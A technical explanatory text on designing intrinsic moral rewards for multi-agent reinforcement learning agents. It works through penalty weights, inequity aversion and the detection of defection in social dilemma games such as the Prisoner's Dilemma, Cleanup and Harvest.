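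In the paper's example, garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent gets 20 points for reaching the goal and −1 at every other step. The ethical reward is −10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and +10 for putting it in a bin. Each of three policies is best for some weight on the ethical reward, with these discounted totals from the start.

| Policy | Individual reward | Penalties | Praise | Best when w is |
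|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Move it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The first boundary comes from the same calculation as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Breaking the norm gains 4.67 − 2.27 = 2.4 and incurs a penalty of 10w, so w must exceed 0.24 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. The agent needs a weight above 0.7 before it will also do the praiseworthy thing. At a weight of 0.71, the bin policy has a value of 2.29 and the next-best policy 2.27. This margin is enough for the proof, which concerns optimal policies, but a learner with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily choose the next-best policy.

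A much larger weight would leave a wider margin, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma a designer could find one without an algorithm. The discounted total of payoffs cannot exceed 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and an agent that always cooperates never gets less than 0, so a penalty above 40 makes any violation worse than always cooperating, whatever the partner does. But *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) looks for the smallest weight that works, because an excessive one could lead agents to disregard their own objectives and put their learning at risk. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) likewise explains the minimum weight as a way to interfere with learning as little as possible.

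The 2023 paper extends the method to several agents. The designer changes the rewards in the environment instead of asking each agent to use a lexicographic algorithm, because other people may have built the agents. The designer first computes the desired joint behaviour. Then, for each agent in turn, the designer holds the others to that behaviour and computes the weight that agent needs. The largest of these weights applies to every agent.

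They tested the method on a game in which two agents each need ten apples to survive and one is better at gathering them. The agents can put spare apples in a donation box or take apples from it. With a box that held five apples, the weaker gatherer needed a weight of 2.6 and the stronger one 1.6, so the designers used the larger weight. The weight was 2.2 for a box that held one apple and 1.9 for a box that held fifteen. Because the weight neither rises nor falls steadily with the size of the box, a designer could not easily have guessed it. Both agents survived in 40% of simulations when trained on their individual rewards alone, and in all simulations when trained with the computed weights.

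To do this, the designer needs to know every reward, how each move changes the state, and what the other agents will do. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) describe the multi-agent process as applicable only to small problems and propose an extension based on deep learning. The apple game had 18,432 states even after the designers simplified it.

The proof for several agents also requires each agent to have one norm-compliant policy that earns the most among such policies, whatever the other agents do. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the conditional-cooperation penalty does not meet this requirement. After mutual defection the norm allows either move, and the better move depends on the partner. Defecting is better against a partner that always defects, but a patient agent does better by cooperating with a partner that plays tit for tat. A penalty above 40 would still prevent exploitation,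 but the theorem does not guarantee how the agents will behave when the norm allows either move.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot encode a norm

Programmers often add rewards to speed up learning, and one popular way of doing so can never enforce a norm. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

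F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a designer tries to discourage exploitation by giving the state "partner cooperated, agent defected" a potential of −3 and every other state 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that exploits its partner once receives a penalty of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on entering the state. When it leaves in the next round, it receives a reward of 3, which is worth 2.7 after discounting and cancels the penalty. An agent that stays in the state by exploiting a cooperator forever receives the same penalty, then a reward of 0.3 in every later round. Those rewards also total 2.7 after discounting.

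In general, when the shaping terms are summed over time with discounting, they all cancel except −Φ for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such shaping never changes which policies are optimal. This is useful when the designer only wants to guide exploration, but a norm has to make some profitable policies unprofitable. The conditional-cooperation penalty does this because no later term cancels it. Against a constant cooperator, an agent that always defects incurs a total discounted penalty of ξ/(1 − γ), while one that always cooperates incurs none.

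Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Shaping does not change the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so a suitable potential might lead learners towards cooperation. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and shaping cannot create another.

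### Payoffs that change during training

A sufficient ξ may become insufficient if the payoffs change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that reward or penalise one another. Although these incentives come from other agents rather than from within, the same arithmetic applies because they are also added to game payoffs.

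In MATE, an existing method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. Altmann and colleagues tested it in a Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens worth 1, the minimum needed to make cooperation worthwhile. They then rescaled the payoffs over 4,000 stages of training while preserving the dilemma. Under the four schedules, payoffs rose steadily to five times their original size, shrank towards zero, started at ten times the original and rose in steps, or oscillated. The researchers ran each method 20 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in three larger games about collecting coins or apples. Agents using MATE cooperated well when payoffs were constant. When payoffs changed, they still did so only in the apple game with steadily rising payoffs, and in some of the other cases they cooperated less than agents with no incentives.

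An intrinsic penalty of 3 would also fail on the steadily rising schedule. The gain from exploiting a cooperator starts at 1 and reaches 3 halfway through training, after which breaking the norm gains an agent more than the penalty takes away. This threshold does not explain why MATE also deteriorated when payoffs shrank, since a token worth 1 was then more than large enough. That result suggests that a fixed incentive can also be too large relative to the payoffs.

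Many learning programs rescale rewards automatically, which protected the agents without incentives from the changes. This would not restore the effect of an added penalty if the program rescales only the sum of reward and penalty, because dividing both 37 and 30 by the same number still leaves defection with the higher total.

DRIVE, the method Altmann and colleagues propose, computes each incentive from the payoffs. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and both adjust their rewards by this amount. If one player steadily exploits another, the adjustment swaps their payoffs. The incentive grows and shrinks with the payoffs, and cooperation survived all four schedules, with brief dips when the oscillating payoffs came close to zero. The method's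 weakness is that it relies on honest reporting, because a defector that sends no report keeps its full payoff.

A designer could make an intrinsic penalty adapt in a similar way by setting ξ to, say, three times the current gap between the payoffs for exploitation and mutual cooperation. Multiplying the payoffs by ten would then raise ξ from 3 to 30. The agent could estimate the gap from its own payoffs without relying on anyone's report, but it would have to exploit a cooperator occasionally to keep the estimate current.

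## Penalising unequal outcomes instead of actions

A fixed penalty for defecting stops working when the gain from defecting exceeds it. A designer can avoid this by computing the penalty from the agents' payoffs. An agent then loses reward for ending up with more or less than others, regardless of which actions caused the difference.

### Envy and guilt

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but will also pay to punish free riders. They showed that both findings make sense if some people dislike unequal results. For two players, their formula is:

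Uᵢ = rᵢ − α max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff and rⱼ is the other player's. The player loses α for every point by which it is behind and β for every point by which it is ahead. In larger groups, each loss is an average over the other players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the formula into a reward for learning agents and loosely described α as envy and β as guilt.

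With Leibo and colleagues' payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives the agent these values.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 − 4α |
| **Defect** | 4 − 4β | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when β is above 1/4. If the partner defects, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth at most 0, so defecting is better whatever the weights are. An agent with enough guilt therefore does best by matching its partner's action. The penalty for defecting against a cooperator enforces only cooperation with cooperators.

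The threshold is the gain from exploiting a partner (1 point) divided by the payoff gap this creates (4 points), so it does not depend on the units. If all payoffs are ten times larger, the agent compares 30 with 40 − 40β, and β must still exceed 1/4.

The agent needs no memory of earlier rounds, but it moves at the same time as its partner, so it has to act on what it expects the partner to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better when p is above (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β). With β = 1/2, p must exceed 1/2 if the agent feels no envy (α = 0) and 5/6 if α = 1, because an envious agent has more to lose from being exploited. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β), although Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. Under that assumption, defecting is always better against a partner that moves at random.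 Two such agents learning from scratch would therefore start out favouring defection, even if mutual cooperation would suit them both once they reached it.

The formula produces reciprocal behaviour by penalising unequal results, whatever actions led to them. An agent that cooperates and is exploited therefore loses 4α, even though it has broken no norm. The formula also ignores the players' intentions, which other models of fairness take into account.

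An agent can also equalise results by making someone poorer. Hughes and colleagues tested this in small games modelled on laboratory experiments. In one, the other player started with twice as many apples, and the agent could press a button that removed those not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. In another game, the agent started with all the apples and could press a button to send its remaining ones to the other player. Guilty agents did so, though this left them with fewer apples. Selfish agents pressed neither button.

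### Agents that learn only from outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt's formula subtracts penalties from the player's own payoff. In their two-player study, Tennant and colleagues went further and rewarded some agents only according to a judgement of the outcome. The utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs. The equality agent's reward is 1 minus the ratio of the payoffs' absolute difference to their sum. The rewards below use that study's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

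| Outcome | Payoffs | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 |
| One exploits the other | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |

Switching from defecting to cooperating raises the total by 1 whatever the partner does, so the utilitarian agent learned to cooperate with everyone. The selfish agent exploited it in every run.

The equality agent scores highest when it matches its partner's move, and it has no reason to prefer 3 points each to 2 points each. It defended itself against the selfish agent by defecting in every run. But two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of their runs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player only 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 4, they did so in 40% of runs. Fehr and Schmidt's formula includes the player's own payoff, so it would favour the higher of two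 equal payoffs.

Against a partner that always cooperates, the equality agent should cooperate too, since that earns 1 instead of 0.4. But after 10,000 rounds it was exploiting cooperative partners in 15 to 20% of runs. Against the utilitarian agent, it always defected in 9% of runs and alternated between the two moves in another 11%. Tennant and colleagues traced this to slow learning. When they extended training to 50,000 rounds, the exploitation disappeared.

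The rewards may explain why learning was slow. While the partner moves at random, both moves earn the equality agent 0.7 on average, so which move gets the higher estimate depends on chance. Because every reward is positive and the estimates start at 0, the estimate for the move the agent favours keeps rising for a long time, even if that move is the worse one. The agent penalised for defecting against a cooperator doesn't have this problem, because a single violation is enough to make it prefer cooperating.

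Tennant and colleagues also tested their agents against fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that always defects exploited the utilitarian agent but not the equality agent. The equality agent defected back in half of the runs, which the researchers attributed to random play between two equally good moves. It had never defected against the selfish learner, even though that learner also ended up always defecting. Always breaking ties in favour of cooperation could not produce both results, so tie-breaking alone does not explain why the selfish learner exploited the equality agent every time.

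A third agent's reward combined equality with kindness, which rewards cooperating with anyone. If equality has weight b and kindness has weight 1 − b, cooperating with a defector is worth 0.4b + (1 − b) and defecting back is worth b, so defecting back should be better once b exceeds 0.625. In the experiments, the mixed agent avoided exploitation only when b was above 0.8, and it then behaved like a pure equality agent. With equal weights, it was indistinguishable from the kindness agent. Slow learning may again explain why the observed threshold was higher than predicted, because cooperating earns more while the partner is still moving at random, whatever the weights.

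### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt in two five-player grid games where agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water and stops apples from growing in a separate field. An agent has to leave the field to clear the waste and earns nothing for doing so. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby. The chance of regrowing at each step is 5% with three or more neighbouring apples, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so apples never regrow in an area that agents have stripped. In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

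Agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at each step would make whoever had just eaten look rich. The researchers therefore compared running totals of reward that fade over time. After each step, an agent's total e becomes γλe + r, where γ is the discount factor, λ is a second number that controls the fading, and r is the new reward.

Smoothing increases the penalty for persistent inequality. Suppose the running totals shrink by a tenth per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that exploits its partner once opens a gap of 4 and keeps losing reward as the gap shrinks to 3.6, 3.24 and so on. If it exploits its partner in every round, the gap grows towards 40. A guilt weight of 0.05 then takes away 2 points per round, twice the gain from defecting. Without smoothing, the weight would have to exceed 0.25 to outweigh that gain. This may be why Hughes and colleagues got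 their strongest results with a guilt weight as small as β = 0.05, alongside α = 5. Because the smoothed penalty depends on past rewards, they let every agent observe all the running totals.

Selfish agents failed in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group felt guilt, two of them regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was much higher than that of selfish agents. Clearing waste quickly reduces guilt because it produces apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help, since fining someone doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

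In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, and envy improved them much more. A single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that overharvested. The formula makes such fines worthwhile. An agent with α = 5 that is 10 points behind one of its four rivals and level with the rest loses 12.5 points per step. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 point and falls 1 point behind the other three, which takes away another 3.75. The agent has no rule against overharvesting. It fines whoever is ahead, and in Harvest the leader is often the agent taking too much. The fines used up much of what the group gained, and Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient".

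The intrinsic reward stopped helping when the researchers delayed it, which supports their view that it works as an early warning. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so a selfish learner struggles to connect the damage to the act, whereas guilt or a fine follows soon after it.

Guilt helped only when enough of the group had it. An agent without guilt can stay in the field and eat the apples that grow because others clean, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". A guilty agent will defect against defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this strategy does not carry over well to Cleanup, where the agent cannot withhold clean water from one particular player.

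### Aiming for a share of the reward

Envy and guilt both treat equality as the ideal. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let the ideal vary. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how people weigh their own results against those of others. The current split of rewards defines an angle:

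θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent's angle is 0° when it has everything, 45° when it has as much as the others have on average, and 90° when the others have everything. Each agent has a target angle and receives its own reward minus w times the distance between the target and its current angle.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give an angle of 45°, while exploiting a partner gives 0°. An agent that aims for 45° misses by 45° (0.785 radians) when it exploits its partner, so w must exceed 1/0.785 = 1.27 to outweigh the 1 point it gains. Because the angle does not grow with the payoffs, w must exceed 12.7 if the payoffs are ten times larger, which is the same weakness that a penalty of fixed size has.

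McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play versions of Harvest and Cleanup. They set w to 0.2 in Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup after trying several values. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean. The table shows the group's average total reward and, in brackets, an equality score that is 1 when all agents earn the same.

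| Targets | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

In Harvest, populations that aimed for equal shares came closest to equality but earned little more than selfish ones. In Cleanup, they earned almost nothing. Agents can meet a 45° target by earning equally little, and the equality agent had the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

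The altruists earned far more reward but divided it unequally. Each preferred that others eat the apples, so most did the work that kept apples growing, while a few specialised in eating them.

McKee and colleagues credit variety with preventing this split. But they did not train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the table cannot separate the effect of variety from that of a slightly less extreme target. Among the varied populations, those with a wider spread of targets had somewhat higher median rewards in Harvest when the mean target was high, but the researchers found no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup.

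### Inequality that nobody caused

Comparing payoffs tells us about conduct only if equal conduct leads to equal payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and receives five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with the first prisoner's payoff listed first.

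| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both cooperate, the second prisoner is 5 years worse off. Defecting against a cooperator shortens its own sentence by a year and narrows the gap to 2 years, so envy adds 3α to its incentive to defect. If the first prisoner's guilt weight is above 1/3, it does better to cooperate even when the second defects, because defecting back would widen the gap from 2 years to 5. The second prisoner therefore exploits the first indefinitely, under the same formula that produced reciprocity between equal players.

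Demir and colleagues saw related failures in a ten-player Harvest game in which five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. With the envy and guilt formula, the low earners stopped moving. With social value orientation, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners, which removed the targets from play for 25 steps and narrowed the gap in rewards.

Their main remedy is to rescale each agent's running total using the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far. In the prison example, rescaling each prisoner's payoffs gives both prisoners 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, so the extra sentence no longer counts as inequality. The revised rewards also included different weights for different agents and information shared between neighbours. Agents with these rewards cooperated more, and the low earners stopped singling out the high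 earners. But rescaling treats the original difference as legitimate, which is a moral judgement. A designer who thought the extra five years unjust would not want the agents to ignore them.

### How much guilt

A guilt weight can also be too high. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested the agent from Hughes and colleagues' study with a newer learning algorithm. In Cleanup, agents with a strong guilt weight stopped eating entirely, which is a quicker way to avoid getting ahead than cleaning. In a seven-player version of Harvest, the inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total reward fell to −1,935 per episode. If nobody ate anything, that is about 38 successful hits, each of which takes 51 points from the group. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents also lost much of their harvest to fines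 but still did better than selfish ones, so the result seems to depend heavily on the weights, the number of players and the learning method.

Designers usually find a suitable weight by trying several. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure one in people instead. They used data from 40 volunteers who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness. They estimated that a partner's bad result lowered a volunteer's happiness by 1.118 points more on a 100-point scale when the volunteer had made the choice than when the partner had.

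They used this number as the guilt weight for agents in a similar game. An agent lost reward if it chose the lottery and its partner then received less than the lottery's average payoff. This penalty depends on an action and an outcome, and does not compare the partner's payoff with the agent's own. The agents chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the 48% for people. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the rates were 40%, 15% and 10%.

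The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with several times as much as estimated. The estimate is also measured in points of happiness per bad result, whereas the agents' penalty multiplies it by the size of the partner's shortfall, and nothing in the data shows that the two scales should agree. Mehta and Shah trained each version with a single random seed, so the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance.

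### What the agents have to observe

Envy and guilt require an agent to know others' payoffs, not just their last moves. This requirement is easy to meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that knows the payoff table can infer its partner's payoff from its own. For example, an agent that received 4 knows that its partner received 0.

In most other settings an agent cannot see another's reward. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents this information, while Mohamed and colleagues had each agent estimate it. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same model to estimate other agents' rewards from what they observe and do. For example, an agent that has learned what eating an apple is worth to itself can recognise that another agent has gained something similar by eating one.

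The agents also estimated what others were likely to earn in future. *Inequity aversion*, as Hughes and colleagues defined it, depends only on past rewards, a limitation that *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also notes. An agent that has just cleaned the river therefore counts as poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that estimated both present and future rewards earned more than those that saw the true rewards. Each of the five agents using estimates ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

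The method still requires each agent to see everything the others observe and do during training. Its estimates of the others' rewards are accurate only if all agents value the same things equally. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a small window of the map, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed, mainly because their estimates of future rewards became misleading.

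In return, a designer who penalises outcomes does not have to say which actions are wrong. Guilty agents in Cleanup learned to clear waste even though nobody had defined cleaning as a duty. To penalise actions, the designer would have to define the wrong ones, and neither Cleanup nor Harvest has a move called "defect". Even eating an apple, which is harmless when the orchard is full, ruins the patch if that apple is the last one there.

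## Recognising a violation when no action is labelled as defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the record of moves shows whether an agent has defected against a cooperator. When agents walk around a map and gather resources, the record contains only steps, turns and pick-ups, so the designer needs another way to decide which of them count as defection.

The game Coins illustrates the difficulty. Two players move around a grid of 25 squares on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also makes that player lose 2 points. A step to the left may be harmless, or it may take the other player's coin. A designer who understands the game can still write the trigger by hand and penalise the agent for every coin it takes of the other player's colour. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social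 Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses handwritten measures of this kind for three games. They count the other player's coins an agent takes in Coins, the waste it removes in Cleanup, and the apples near each one it eats in Harvest.

These measures work only if the designer already knows what cooperation looks like in each game. Otherwise the agent has to estimate it, either from how actions affect other players or from what other players punish.

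### Matching a partner's niceness

Eccles and colleagues trained two types of agent together. An innovator seeks only its own game reward. An imitator seeks game reward too, but it also learns what the innovator's actions are worth to it. From experience it estimates its own future reward given the innovator's state, V(s), and given both the innovator's state and action, Q(s, a). The niceness of an action is the difference:

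n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive value means the action leaves the imitator better off than it would have expected from the innovator in that position. A player's overall niceness N is the sum of these values over an episode, with older actions counting for less. The imitator's intrinsic reward is −(N of imitator − N of innovator)².

The effect is easy to see with the hand-written measure for Coins, which counts each wrong coin as −1. If the innovator has just taken one and the imitator none, the gap is 1 and the imitator loses 1 point, before any scaling. The imitator can close the gap by taking a wrong coin itself, or wait for it to shrink. If the count fades by a tenth at each step, the penalty falls to 0.12 after ten steps. The imitator therefore has a reason to retaliate, whereas the penalty for defecting against a cooperator leaves retaliation optional. It also loses reward for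 being nicer than its partner, so an imitator whose partner keeps taking wrong coins is penalised for not taking them.

The imitator scores its own conduct by feeding its states and actions into the network it trained on the innovator's. This makes sense only if the two players' situations mirror each other, so in Coins the researchers had to swap the colours in the innovator's view. The network's estimates are also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes. The researchers therefore added a further penalty for straying from the innovator's policy, which made cooperation more stable but did not improve cooperation when used alone.

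In Coins, the network identified defection without a label. After training, it gave the innovator's thefts an average niceness of −0.35, while picking up one's own coin and all other moves scored within 0.01 of zero. The innovator learned to take fewer of the wrong coins because the imitator reciprocated, even though the innovator's own reward had no moral term. Pairs earned more than two selfish agents did, but less than Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents, which switch between two separately trained policies and came close to perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a selfish partner learns more easily from an all-or-nothing response.

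In Cleanup and Harvest, one innovator and four imitators also did much better than five selfish agents. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clear waste and several imitators followed. The researchers then let several copies of a trained innovator continue learning together without any imitators. Their contributions quickly fell, so the innovator had learned that cleaning increases its own reward when others copy it, and had not learned a norm.

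### Keeping an account of help and harm

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use a similar measure but let the agent settle its scores. They define one player's influence on another as the other's expected return after an action, minus its expected return averaged over the actions the first player usually takes. An agent of their type, a Reciprocator, keeps a balance B with its partner. The balance rises by the partner's influence on the agent and falls by the agent's influence on the partner. At each step the agent's intrinsic reward is:

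B × (influence of its own action on the partner)

Suppose the balance is 0 and the partner's action leaves the Reciprocator 2 points worse off than expected. The balance drops to −2. If the Reciprocator then makes the partner 2 points worse off, it earns an intrinsic reward of (−2) × (−2) = 4, and the balance returns to 0. Making the partner 2 points better off would instead have earned it −4 and left the balance at −4. Once the balance is back at 0, further harm brings no intrinsic reward.

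This should prevent the endless retaliation that a single defection can set off between two tit-for-tat players. If both players are Reciprocators and measure influence in the same way, the offender's balance is +2 after the offence, and the victim's retaliation brings both balances to 0 at the same time. Until then, the offender earns reward for helping the victim.

Zhou and colleagues first tested Reciprocators in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Two ordinary selfish learners averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner faced a Reciprocator, it averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03, so both cooperated nearly all the time. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps. LOLA, which anticipates its partner's learning, had earned about 2 when it had to estimate its partner's policy.

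The weakness of this approach is that it measures a player's influence against what that player usually does. In Leibo and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that cooperates gives the agent 3 points more than one that defects, whatever the agent does. If the partner cooperates with probability p, then in the current round alone its influence is 3(1 − p) when it cooperates and −3p when it defects.

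| Partner's usual rate of cooperation | Influence of cooperating | Influence of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 99% | 0.03 | −2.97 |
| 1% | 2.97 | −0.03 |

Reliable cooperators get almost no credit and habitual defectors almost no blame. The same is true of niceness, because V(s) is also an average over the innovator's usual actions.

When Zhou and colleagues let agents learn from sampled games, the Reciprocator taught an ordinary learner to cooperate. As this cooperation became predictable, the learner's influence shrank towards zero, and the Reciprocator mainly followed the game reward and started to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more, its influence grew again, and the cycle repeated. Estimating the usual behaviour from older episodes slows this cycle. The fixed penalty for defecting against a cooperator doesn't cause it, because the penalty stays the same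 however often the partner has cooperated.

### Judging a partner by one's own payoffs

A Reciprocator has to observe everyone's actions and rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent that needs only its own reward. They first train two policies: a cooperative one, by rewarding both players for their joint total, and a selfish one. They then estimate the average reward the agent should receive if both players cooperate, ρ_CC, and if it alone cooperates, ρ_CD, and set a threshold between the two:

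T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

The agent follows the cooperative policy while its average reward is above T, and the selfish policy otherwise. The number α sets how lenient the agent is.

The method has a rule for switching policies but no intrinsic penalty. The rule still covers half of the trigger for a penalty, which is whether the partner has been cooperating. A designer could add a penalty for leaving the cooperative policy while the agent's average reward is above T.

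Peysakhovich and Lerer tested it in a game called Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and swim to the other side, where they mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner. An agent that finds few mature fish on its side can infer that its partner is probably catching the young ones. With α at 0.05, the agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them. They also proved that, in the long run, a partner that keeps the agent's average below T earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

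"In the long run" matters because a partner's good record can offset later exploitation in the average. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for being exploited, α = 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.85. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's average payoff would fall below the threshold only on the sixth exploitation, whereas tit for tat would retaliate after the first.

Luck is a bigger problem for recognising violations. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of the video game Pong in which a player gains 1 point for scoring and the opponent loses 2, so two cooperative players just hit the ball back and forth. In a second version, the opponent has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, which is the same loss on average. The table shows how many fewer points each agent earned against a defector than a defector would have earned in its place.

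| Agent | Loss is certain | Loss is rare and random |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Judges by payoffs received | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| Judges by expected effect of each action | 5.2 | 3.1 |

The agent in the last row comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich's earlier work. It simulates the likely results of each of its partner's actions, which takes far more computation but does not depend on the harm having already happened. When losses were random, a partner of the payoff-judging agent earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating, so the agent no longer deterred defection. The payoff-judging agent also cannot detect harm to a third player, because that harm does not affect its own reward.

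### Training a detector of defection

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, train a separate network to spot defection and grade it. The network takes in what the agent sees and what the other players are doing, and assigns a probability to each action one particular player could take. Training shifts probability towards the actions that would leave the agent with the least reward, while a term weighted by β keeps the probabilities spread out. At the optimum, an action's probability is proportional to e^(−r/β), where r is the agent's reward if that player takes the action.

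An action counts as defection if the trained network assigns it a probability above 1/k, where k is the number of available actions. Its severity is that probability divided by the probability of the most harmful action. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pool, the severity was 1 for paying nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two partial contributions, and 0 for paying in full.

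The agent uses these grades to fine other players. A fine lowers the reward of both players in proportion to the severity, and the agent fines less often if earlier fines have not reduced defection. In Coins, Tang and colleagues set the full fine at 1.1, just above the 1 point that a stolen coin brings. An intrinsic penalty has to exceed the same gain. When they replaced the detector with an untrained network, the group's total reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in Coins and from 119.6 to 31.8 in a game about clearing snow.

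However, the definition of defection is relative to the player's other options, which a moral norm would not be. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is above 1/k unless all of the player's actions are equally good for the agent. Suppose a player has four options, three of which give the agent 10 points and one 9. With β = 1, the last option has a probability of 0.48, well above 0.25. Because it is the worst of the four, it gets the full severity of 1, the same as stealing from the agent when the other options were harmless.

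The network also learns from the agent's reward at the current step, so it should work less well when the harm comes much later. It worked in one case of lasting damage, a foraging game in which picking a forbidden berry permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1.

All of this concerns what others do to the agent, and the result is a sanction. For an intrinsic penalty, the designer would have to train the network on the partner's rewards and apply it to the agent's own actions. The penalty could then be ξ multiplied by the severity of the harm, making it larger for serious harms than for minor ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the penalty could be a flat 5 because there was only one way to defect.

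### Learning from what the group punishes

An agent may not need to measure harm at all if the other players already react to it. In the Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, every agent learns from a public record of punishments. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record shows what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to estimate Ψ, the probability that the group would punish what it sees. It then receives an intrinsic reward for its own use of the beam:

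- +α if it fires and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it fires and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not fire

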